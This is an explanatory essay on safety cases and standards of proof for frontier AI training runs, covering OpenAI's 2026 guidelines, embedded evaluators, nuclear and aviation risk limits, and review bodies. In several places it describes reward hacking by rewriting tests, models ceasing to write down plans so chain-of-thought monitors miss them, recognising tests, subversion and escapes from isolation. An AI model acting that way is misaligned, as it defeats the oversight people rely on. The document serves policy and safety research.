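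Each number in that calculation needs its own evidence. The 7 points come from earlier runs and might not hold for a run with a new training method. The 60% is harder to support, because nobody can safely find out by experiment exactly where a model becomes dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that thresholds for reporting an ability be set well below the level at which its risks become unacceptable, and very conservatively while the science of testing AI is immature. This makes a mistake about the 60% less likely to matter, but it also stops some runs that could safely have continued.

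### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply several of these ideas to frontier reinforcement learning runs. Their three parts cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

The technical part begins with alignment. According to 卜, people and automated tools should review the training data, and staff should adjust the graders so that they reward the right behaviour. AI agents should find and repair faulty training environments. For example, if a programming task gives a high score whenever a program passes its tests, a model could learn to rewrite the tests and leave the program broken, which researchers call reward hacking. Under the guidelines, staff should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

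Mowshowitz lists further items from this part, including analysis of earlier runs, stress tests of the worst case, and a rule against training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If graders penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing down the plan. The model would then look better to reviewers, but they would have lost one of the best ways to find out what it was doing.

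The guidelines treat containment and monitoring more like ordinary security. They ask for several layers of protection, tamper-proof records of the agents' activity, and an automatic pause if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. The monitors should be good at catching known kinds of misbehaviour, but they may miss unknown kinds. This is an obvious defeater (a reason the safety argument could fail), so the case has to say what would happen if they did.

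The operational part covers how staff write, check and withdraw the case. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The executives in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is true. If staff discover something that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately start a plan for pausing every affected run. A case written under these guidelines can therefore expire, as Clymer and colleagues recommended.

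Staff must also be able to roll a model back to an earlier version. That may not be enough if the faulty version has already influenced other models, so OpenAI wants a quick way to trace every later use of a misaligned model, IT之家 reported. Those uses include generating training data and grading other models' work. Without such tracing, a developer could delete the model and still train its successor on data the model had written.

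Another operational item is whether the case accounts for all residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. Mowshowitz worries about the habit of listing risks. A long list can look complete and still omit the most important risk, which in an AI model may come from an ability that no earlier model had.

Under the guidelines, researchers should trace a serious incident to its cause in the training process. They might repeat part of the training with one element removed, or put the model back in the same situation many times to see how often it misbehaves. Employees would get regular updates during the investigation and could request the original records. OpenAI would inform affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings afterwards.

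These investigations provide evidence for later cases, so it matters what counts as an incident. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count any attempt or intention to misbehave, even if a safeguard stops the model or it gives up for tactical reasons. If a case reported no incidents under a narrower definition, a reviewer could not tell whether the model had never tried to misbehave, which would support an argument that it is trustworthy, or had tried many times and been stopped by safeguards, which would defeat that argument.

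OpenAI says that full safety cases for AI are difficult to write because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A safety case for further training faces this problem because it must cover a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI was still putting its guidelines into practice when it published them, and it resumed training its most capable models three days later, on 1 October. Mowshowitz thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would be far better than current practice but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

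### What companies publish about risk

Companies also publish risk reports, which can resemble safety cases. A risk report describes how dangerous a model might be and what precautions the company has taken. Its author can be thorough and honest and conclude that the risk is high. A safety case with that conclusion would fail, and under a default-halt rule the work would stop. An unfavourable Risk Report from Anthropic would not stop the work, because the company has dropped its pledge to pause.

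An older requirement was closer to a safety case. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes a rule that the developer must write an "affirmative case" about models pursuing misaligned goals. It had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

These documents also differ in what they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 policy that addresses Californian and European law, describes risk assessments for models that OpenAI has deployed to the public and for some internal uses in which a model might get round human oversight. A reviewer deciding on a training run needs evidence about that run. An assessment of a model already deployed would help only if the developer could also argue that the new model will resemble it in the ways that matter.

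Outside evaluators may soon publish evidence closer to what a training case requires. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will spend four months inside OpenAI with a team of six. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it will assess four claims about subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

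Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A reviewer could use such a report as evidence, but might have to accept some conclusions without seeing all the information they are based on.

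### A case for one training run

Suppose a developer wants to continue reinforcement learning on a model that its staff already use. The top claim of its safety case is that continuing the run to the next checkpoint will not lead to serious harm outside the company. The run takes place on an isolated computing cluster without internet access. It may use at most twice as much computation as the model's reinforcement learning so far, with three checkpoints on the way, and it must stop early if the model reaches a set score on a test of breaking into computers. Any use of the new model by staff would need a separate safety case.

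The table sets out a skeleton for this case. Four of its sub-claims come from the ones that Apollo will assess at OpenAI.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not encourage subversion | Reviews of tasks and graders; analysis of earlier runs | Reviewers missed a task that rewards it |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Tests and stress tests of the latest checkpoint | The model recognised the tests |
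| The model has not attempted subversion in use | Records of internal use, including failed attempts | Monitors missed some attempts |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt (**weakest step**) | How often monitors catch misbehaviour that testers plant | The model stops writing down its plans |
| Capability stays below the limit until the next checkpoint | Forecasts from smaller runs; gains between earlier checkpoints | A sudden jump in ability |
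| Isolation would hold if the model tried to get out | Independent tests of the isolation | A flaw that nobody has found |
| Staff could stop the run and undo its effects | Rehearsed pauses; records of where the model's output went | Another model has already trained on that output |

The claim about monitors is the weakest for two reasons. OpenAI's experience suggests that the claim becomes less true as a model becomes more capable, so evidence from the start of the run will overstate how well monitoring works at the end. Other claims also depend on it. Reviewers may read the model's reasoning to find out whether it has been exploiting a faulty task, whether it noticed that it was being tested, and whether it tried anything during internal use. These would appear on a chart as separate lines of argument, but all of them would weaken if the model stopped writing down its plans.

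The developer can at least measure the decline. Testers could plant 100 examples of misbehaviour at each checkpoint, for instance by instructing a copy of the model to cheat secretly, and count how many the monitors catch. Suppose the developer commits in the safety case to stopping if the number falls below 90. The monitors catch 95 at the start of the run, 91 at the first checkpoint and 84 at the second. The developer then stops the run, even though the model has caused no trouble and its capability is still below the limit.

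The dissenting report should probably concentrate on the planted examples. A model that cheats because someone told it to may leave more traces in its reasoning than one that learned to cheat during training, so the true detection rates could be lower than 95, 91 and 84. The developer could answer by deliberately training a smaller model on faulty tasks until it cheated without instructions, and showing that the monitors caught its cheating about as often.

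To restart the run, the developer would have to repair the monitoring or depend on it less. The developer could look for evidence of subversion in the model's internal workings, which doesn't require the model to write anything down. Or it could set a lower capability limit and argue that a model below that limit could not do serious harm even if nobody noticed what it was doing. The second option would be quicker to write up, but the run would end sooner. If the model had already passed the lower limit, the developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

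## How strong the argument must be

In the safety case for one training run, the developer promised to stop if its monitors caught fewer than 90 of 100 planted examples of misbehaviour. A reviewer could have insisted on 99 or settled for 60. The right threshold depends on the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence and argument must be before the work may go ahead.

The standard for a safety claim has two parts, which are how much risk the claim allows and how sure the reviewer must be that the claim is true. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. The reviewer thinks this is 60% likely to be true, and that the chance would be 1 in 100 if it were false. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 250. If the reviewer were 95% sure of the claim, the overall chance would fall to about 1 in 2,000, which is still 50 times what the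 developer claimed. A rule for AI therefore needs to specify both how sure the reviewer must be, as courts usually do, and how much risk is allowed, as safety regulators usually do.

### Standards from the courts

In most civil lawsuits, the side with the burden of proof wins if its account is more likely than not to be true. A default-halt rule with this standard would let work continue whenever a model was more likely to be safe than unsafe. In the earlier example, where 5% of models were unsafe, work on every untested model could continue, because each had a 95% chance of being safe. Work on a model that failed its only test could also continue, because it still had about a 70% chance of being safe. The rule would stop the same models as the danger trigger, so moving the burden of proof to the developer would make no difference once somebody had estimated how likely a model was to be safe.

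Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally refuse to express this standard as a percentage. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A jury that considered a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would convict once it was about 91% sure of guilt.

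"Beyond reasonable doubt" is a demanding standard in a criminal trial, but a reviewer who was 91% sure that a model was safe would be accepting a 9% chance that it was not. The untested model in the worked example would pass again. The standard sounds stricter than a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, but here it allows 90 times as much risk.

How sure the reviewer must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier comparison, a catastrophe caused a billion deaths and a year's halt caused 100,000, so continuing wrongly was 10,000 times as bad as halting wrongly. Blackstone's reasoning would then require the reviewer to be about 99.99% sure that development is safe, which is more than any court expects of a jury.

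### What nuclear regulators accept

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. It has described its mission under a 1974 law as requiring it to provide "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for public health, safety and the environment. This standard has no numerical threshold. In practice, the NRC relies heavily on whether a plant complies with detailed rules on matters such as cooling, backup power and staffing, which regulators have revised over decades of operating experience.

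An AI regulator could also require "reasonable assurance", but it would have no comparable rules to apply. It could check that a computing cluster was isolated or that staff had rehearsed a shutdown, because security engineers have tested methods for both. But nobody has a tested rule for training a model not to deceive its developers, so the reviewer would have to decide what counted as reasonable assurance for that part of the case.

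The NRC's 1986 safety goals say that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying of cancer from other causes, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death from accidents. Cancer kills roughly 1 in 550 Americans each year, or about 1,800 per million, so the cancer goal allows a plant to add fewer than two deaths a year per million people.

This 0.1% is a share of an existing risk. In a version of *Taking control* dated September 2025, Miotti still wrongly described it as a limit on the chance of any increase in risk. No reactor could meet that limit, because reactors release small amounts of radiation in normal operation, so each is almost certain to increase the risk very slightly. If the limit applied only to accidents, a plant with a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that killed thousands of people would meet it. A legislator who copied the figure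 into an AI bill could end up with a rule that was far too strict or far too lax.

The goals also had less legal force than AI policy papers sometimes imply. The NRC has said that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced later decisions, mainly about whether existing plants had to make safety improvements. So American nuclear regulation does not depend on every operator proving that it meets a single numerical standard.

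### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines numbers with a duty to keep improving. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the limits the British nuclear regulator uses for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British courts have interpreted this to mean that an operator must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

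Suppose an AI developer has shown that its risk lies between the two limits. Another layer of monitoring would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 40,000, a reduction worth $250 million on average. If the monitoring cost $400 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the developer would still have to install it, because $400 million is not grossly out of proportion to $250 million. The developer could probably refuse if the monitoring cost $25 billion.

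ALARP is attractive for AI because a reviewer can often judge whether a precaution is practicable without knowing the exact risk. If one company keeps tamper-proof records of its agents' activity, its competitors will find it hard to argue that they can't. But a project might still carry a large risk even with the best available precautions. The upper limit exists to stop such projects, and a developer needs an estimate of the risk to show that its project is below that limit.

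### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, uses much smaller numbers. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of each such failure should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. For a failure that would kill or seriously injure only a few people, the figure is one in 10 million.

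If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year each over 25 years, that adds up to 75 million flight hours. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 7% chance of ever happening to any of those aircraft. The FAA aims for nobody to expect such a failure in the entire service life of an aircraft type. The overall risk is higher because an aircraft can have many possible catastrophic failures.

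The number is only part of what the manufacturer has to show. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. The FAA also generally considers a numerical analysis insufficient by itself, because the calculation is uncertain, and expects engineering judgement alongside it. Where nobody can calculate a probability, as with equipment for escaping after a crash, the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

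An AI regulator could copy this last approach. Nobody can calculate the chance that a model will find a flaw in its isolation, but a regulator could require that the cluster have no physical connection to the internet and that a model be unable to get out unless at least two separate safeguards fail.

### Ceilings proposed for AI

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested eight example limits on the probability of different harms. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and other major threats to national security. It is 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions and for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The last limit is hard to defend because it is 100 times looser than the one for loss of control, even though a group that gained unprecedented power might be able to keep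 it permanently.

These ceilings also don't specify a period, whereas the British nuclear limits apply per plant per year and the aviation figure applies per flight hour. If the 1 in 100,000 limit applied to each new model, and five companies each released four frontier models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 1 in 250 over 20 years. A government that wanted to keep the total below 1 in 100,000 a year would have to divide that allowance among the companies.

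Clymer and colleagues proposed that the chance of an AI system causing a catastrophe before its next reassessment must be below a limit, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe could mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They wanted lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation, and thought that total human disempowerment should have a much lower limit than an accident that killed 10 to 100 people.

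Companies have mostly avoided such numbers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still usually rely on capability thresholds, which leave out how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Many also use marginal risk, the extra risk over a baseline, but choose different baselines.

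A limit on marginal risk can permit a large total risk. If each new model may add 10% to the risk from models already on the market, ten models can raise that risk to 2.6 times its original level without any developer exceeding the limit. Measuring each model against a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine and no AI, would prevent this.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that, until risk estimates become more reliable, numerical ceilings on risk should inform decisions about AI without determining them. One use for the ceilings is to help set capability thresholds. A regulator could choose a ceiling for the risk of AI-enabled biological attacks, ask experts how much help a model could give a novice before the risk exceeded it, and then have developers test whether their models give that much help. The experts' estimate might be wrong, but they could make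 it openly and before a company had a finished model that it wanted to release.

### Why tests cannot prove very small numbers

If a model has never failed in a test, its failure rate is probably low, and a simple calculation shows how low. Let *p* be the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out, and *n* the number of independent trials. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* once that chance has fallen to 5%. For small *p*, this happens when

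***n* is about 3 / *p***

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials if none fail and about 47,000 if one does.

Computers can run 300,000 short tests of an AI model fairly cheaply, but the tests have to be independent and resemble the situations that the claim covers. Testing the same request 30,000 times with small changes in wording reveals little about other requests. No number of tests is enough if the model recognises them as tests.

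A low failure rate per task may also be too high for a whole training run. In the earlier example, a model attempted 200 million tasks in one run. Keeping the chance of any destructive attempt below 1% would require a rate under 1 in 20 billion tasks. Ruling out a higher rate by testing would take 60 billion trials without a destructive attempt, 300 times the number of tasks in the run. So the developer cannot show by testing that the model will never try anything destructive, and has to argue that an attempt would not succeed.

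Aircraft makers cannot show a failure rate of one in a billion hours through testing alone either, because the three billion flight hours needed would keep 1,000 aircraft in the air day and night for more than 340 years. They rely on redundancy instead. If an aircraft has three independent systems for the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A few thousand hours of testing is enough to check each system. The FAA tells manufacturers to look for common causes that could disable several systems together, because the calculation is wrong if, for example, one fire can destroy all three.

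A developer can use the same method for a training run. Suppose the model has a 1 in 20 chance of getting out of its isolation, that staff would fail to stop it 1 time in 5, and that it would then have a 1 in 100 chance of doing serious harm. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000. Unlike a broken aircraft part, however, a model trying to get out might work against all the safeguards at once. A more capable model would probably be better at every step, and if that doubled all three chances, the result would be 1 in 1,250, eight times as high.

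For a catastrophe that has never happened, developers would have to estimate some of these chances from expert opinion. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cautions that such estimates may produce a very broad range of plausible values instead of a clear line, and recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety. If the plausible range for a model runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 falls inside it. Under a default-halt rule, the reviewer should stop the work, because the developer has not ruled out a risk above the ceiling.

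### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety case can reach a very small number by careful reasoning and still be mistaken. Three researchers at Oxford, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. To find the total risk, the reader has to add the risk that remains if it is not:

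**total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)**

Suppose that a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. A reviewer is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks that the chance of catastrophe would be 2% if it were not. The 5% chance that the argument is unsound then adds 5% of 2%, or 1 in 1,000, to the just under one in a million from the case where it is sound. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the safety case. If the developer did more calculations and lowered its claim to one in a billion, the total would barely change.

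Ord and colleagues illustrated the problem with the example of a report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Even if the report had only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the total risk would be just over one in a million. If the disaster happened, the report would almost certainly have been flawed.

Studies in other fields give some idea of how often careful people make mistakes. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and serious errors must be more common than retractions. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying,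 though few would have changed a conclusion. These fields have established methods, whereas developers have only just begun to write safety cases for AI training, so a 5% chance that a safety case has a serious flaw seems optimistic.

Ord and colleagues advised checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In a safety case for a training run, the theory might be that an AI that plans to deceive will reveal this in its written reasoning. The model, meaning a simplified picture of reality, might assume that the planted examples resemble real misbehaviour. The calculations would include the software that counts how many examples the monitors caught. If a reviewer is 90% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations, the argument has about an 85% chance of being sound. If the risk is 2% when the argument is unsound, the total risk is about 1 in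 325.

When a developer's risk estimate is very low, allowing for mistakes nearly always raises it. If the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a million, but it can be higher by far more. When the estimate is 30% or 50%, the true risk is often as likely to be lower as higher.

Physicists have met the same problem when assessing whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The physics may well support a number that low, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. A judge deciding whether to stop the experiment would want to know how likely the physicists were to be wrong.

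A developer can reduce the total risk by adding a second argument that does not depend on the first. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of being unsound, that their flaws are independent, and that the developer needs only one of them to be sound. The chance that both are unsound is then 1 in 400, and the total risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. A third independent argument would bring it to less than 1 in 250,000. Three arguments that all rely on the model's written reasoning would not reduce the risk this much, because their flaws would not be independent.

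The other way to reduce the total is to work with a model that could do little harm even if the argument were wrong. If a model is so weak that the chance of catastrophe without a sound argument is only 1 in 10,000, a single argument that is 95% likely to be sound brings the total to about 1 in 170,000. The developer of a weak model can therefore meet a strict ceiling with a mediocre safety case.

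### Scientific consensus

Some proposals require agreement among experts instead of setting a numerical threshold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to ban companies from building superintelligence without "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

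Requiring consensus reduces the chance that an accepted argument is unsound. Many scientists would look for flaws, including some with no financial interest in the result, so a developer could not succeed by persuading one friendly reviewer. The reduction is smaller than one might expect from the number of scientists, because experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers may share the same mistaken assumption.

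The statement does not specify who counts as a scientist, how many must agree, or how much risk is compatible with "safely". Suppose a government polls 100 experts. Eighty put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and the other twenty put it at one in ten. Most people would call 80% a broad consensus, but the average estimate is 2%, which is 2,000 times the ceiling that Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control. It would be better to ask the experts whether the risk is below a stated limit, and to find out why the twenty disagree before counting the votes.

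Public support is a different kind of condition, because it shows whether people have agreed to take the risk but gives no evidence about whether a system is safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* includes the consent of those affected among the grounds on which organisations judge a risk acceptable. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. It would still work as a ban if nobody could meet the requirement.

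### What a developer could show today

The table sets each standard against what a frontier developer could probably show in late 2026.

| Standard | Source | What the developer must show | Could a developer meet it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Civil lawsuits | The claim is probably true | Yes, for most claims about current models |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | No reasonable doubt that the claim is true | For narrow claims, such as harm from an isolated run before the next checkpoint |
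| Reasonable assurance | American nuclear licensing | Compliance with well-tested rules | For computer security, but no such rules exist for alignment |
| As low as reasonably practicable | British safety law | Risk is below an upper limit, and further precautions would cost far too much | Precautions: yes. Upper limit: only for weaker models |
| Numerical ceiling on minor failures | Safety engineering | For example, fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 tasks | Yes, if the tests are realistic and the model does not recognise them |
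| Numerical ceiling on catastrophe | Nuclear and aviation regulation; AI proposals | For example, less than 1 chance in 100,000 | For weaker models, but not for frontier models |
| Broad scientific consensus | Statement on Superintelligence | Most experts agree that the system will be safe and controllable | For simple systems, but not for superintelligence |

The fourth line shows why a regulator should apply both parts of the British standard. OpenAI could probably show that it had adopted most of the known practicable precautions for its training runs, since its guidelines list many, but it could not use that list to show that the remaining risk was below 1 in 10,000.

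A claim about an isolated training run is among the easier ones for a frontier developer to support, because the run is short and the model has limited access to the world. But OpenAI disclosed three episodes in 2026 in which a model got onto the internet or out of an isolated environment. If OpenAI claimed that its isolation would fail less than once in 1,000 runs, a reviewer would want to know what had changed since those episodes. None of them came close to a catastrophe, so the company could still make a strong argument that the next run would probably do no serious harm. That argument might justify 95% or 99% confidence, possibly more for a short run, but not 99.999%.

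A claim about releasing a model much more capable than any before it would be harder to support. The developer would have little evidence from similar models, millions of people would use it in ways no tester had tried, and the argument would depend on the model's own aims. An honest developer might still be able to show that the model was more likely safe than not. That standard would be far too weak for a model that could cause a catastrophe, for the same reasons that apply to "beyond reasonable doubt".

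A default-halt rule would not work now if it only required each frontier model to meet a risk ceiling of 1 in 100,000. Developers either could not show that they met it or would present a number that nobody should believe. A government would do better to require precautions that make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), numerical limits on the failures that tests can measure, and at least two independent arguments that the model would not cause a catastrophe. The reviewer would still have to judge whether those arguments were good enough, but it would have specific claims to assess.

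### Whether the standard should rise with capability

If the ceiling on total risk stays the same, the argument must become more reliable as models become more dangerous. The next table assumes a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 and ignores the small risk that remains when the argument is sound.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | How sure the reviewer must be that it is sound |
|---|---|
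| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.99% |

Under the same law, a reviewer can accept a 10% chance that the safety argument for the weakest model is wrong, but only a 0.01% chance for the strongest. The evidence also tends to get worse as models get stronger, because they are harder to test and monitor.

Whether the ceiling should also become stricter depends on the harm and benefits at stake. The earlier formula weighs the loss from halting against the loss from a catastrophe. If a new model could kill ten times as many people as the last one, and the loss from halting it would be no greater, the ceiling should be ten times lower. If the new model would also bring ten times the benefits, the ceiling should stay where it was. Greater capability alone does not justify a stricter ceiling, so a model that is simply much better than its predecessor at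 translating novels does not need one.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that people should act on a less probable warning when the possible disaster is larger. One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, as long as someone claimed a large enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply for AI development as a whole, but a weaker one for a single modest training run, where the developer might reasonably put the chance of disaster at one in a million.

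Above some level of danger, lowering the limit on risk further has little effect, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A regulator who changed the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million would mostly get safety cases that claimed a lower risk. It would do better to require more independent arguments, and more outsiders to check them, as capability grows. The FAA's rule against single failures suggests a simple version of this requirement, that no single mistaken assumption in the safety case should be enough to allow a catastrophe. A developer whose whole case depended on reading the model's reasoning would fail it, even if it calculated the risk at one in a billion.

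## Who judges the case, and how the judgment can fail

Whatever standard of proof a rule sets, someone has to decide whether a safety case meets it. That could be the company's own leadership, outside evaluators who work inside the company, an industry-run standards body, or a government agency.

### The company's own leadership

Executives can see everything their staff can see, and they can stop a training run within minutes. If they decide to go ahead, nobody outside the company can overrule them unless a law gives someone that power.

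OpenAI has tried several arrangements. In 2023 it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, and either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. OpenAI said at the time that the board did not cover earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model. By 2025 an internal Safety Advisory Group judged whether safeguards were sufficient. It could only make recommendations, and management decided, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the September 2026 guidelines, several executives can each veto a frontier reinforcement learning run.

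Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw, and each of four executives has a 40% chance of spotting it. One executive deciding alone would miss it 60% of the time. If any of the four can veto the training run, and they read the case independently, all four would miss it only about 13% of the time. But if the training team left a danger out of the case, all four would probably miss it.

A veto also works only if someone is willing to use it. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. The state has yet to prove this in court. In such a culture, an executive might hesitate to hold up a run that the rest of the company was waiting for.

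### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day.

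Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October Anthropic also gave six researchers from METR access, on the most generous terms so far. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that he expected the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents.

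In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares some of the access that the two companies have given since June.

| Evaluator | What it could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, including its written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
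| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, for one researcher each | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but cannot block a report |
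| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Agreed models, periods and claims | OpenAI can redact, but Apollo can explain the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR (2026) disclosed the June terms in its evaluation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports the summer terms, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports Anthropic's. Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish since June, but OpenAI still gives them much less access than its employees have.

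Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for this kind of work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

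Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. This is narrower than the survey METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges, but it is close to the evidence a training gate needs.

Embedded evaluators cannot halt a company's work. They can only publish findings and hope that the company, the press or a government acts on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the outside evaluator in an OpenAI policy proposal from June could not block deployment either. A default-halt rule could change that by barring a run from starting until the evaluators accept the safety case. They would then have to be present whenever a developer reached a gate,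 which a four-month pilot cannot ensure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for escalating concerns.

### An industry standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund to regulate their own industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

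AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deception. At first companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

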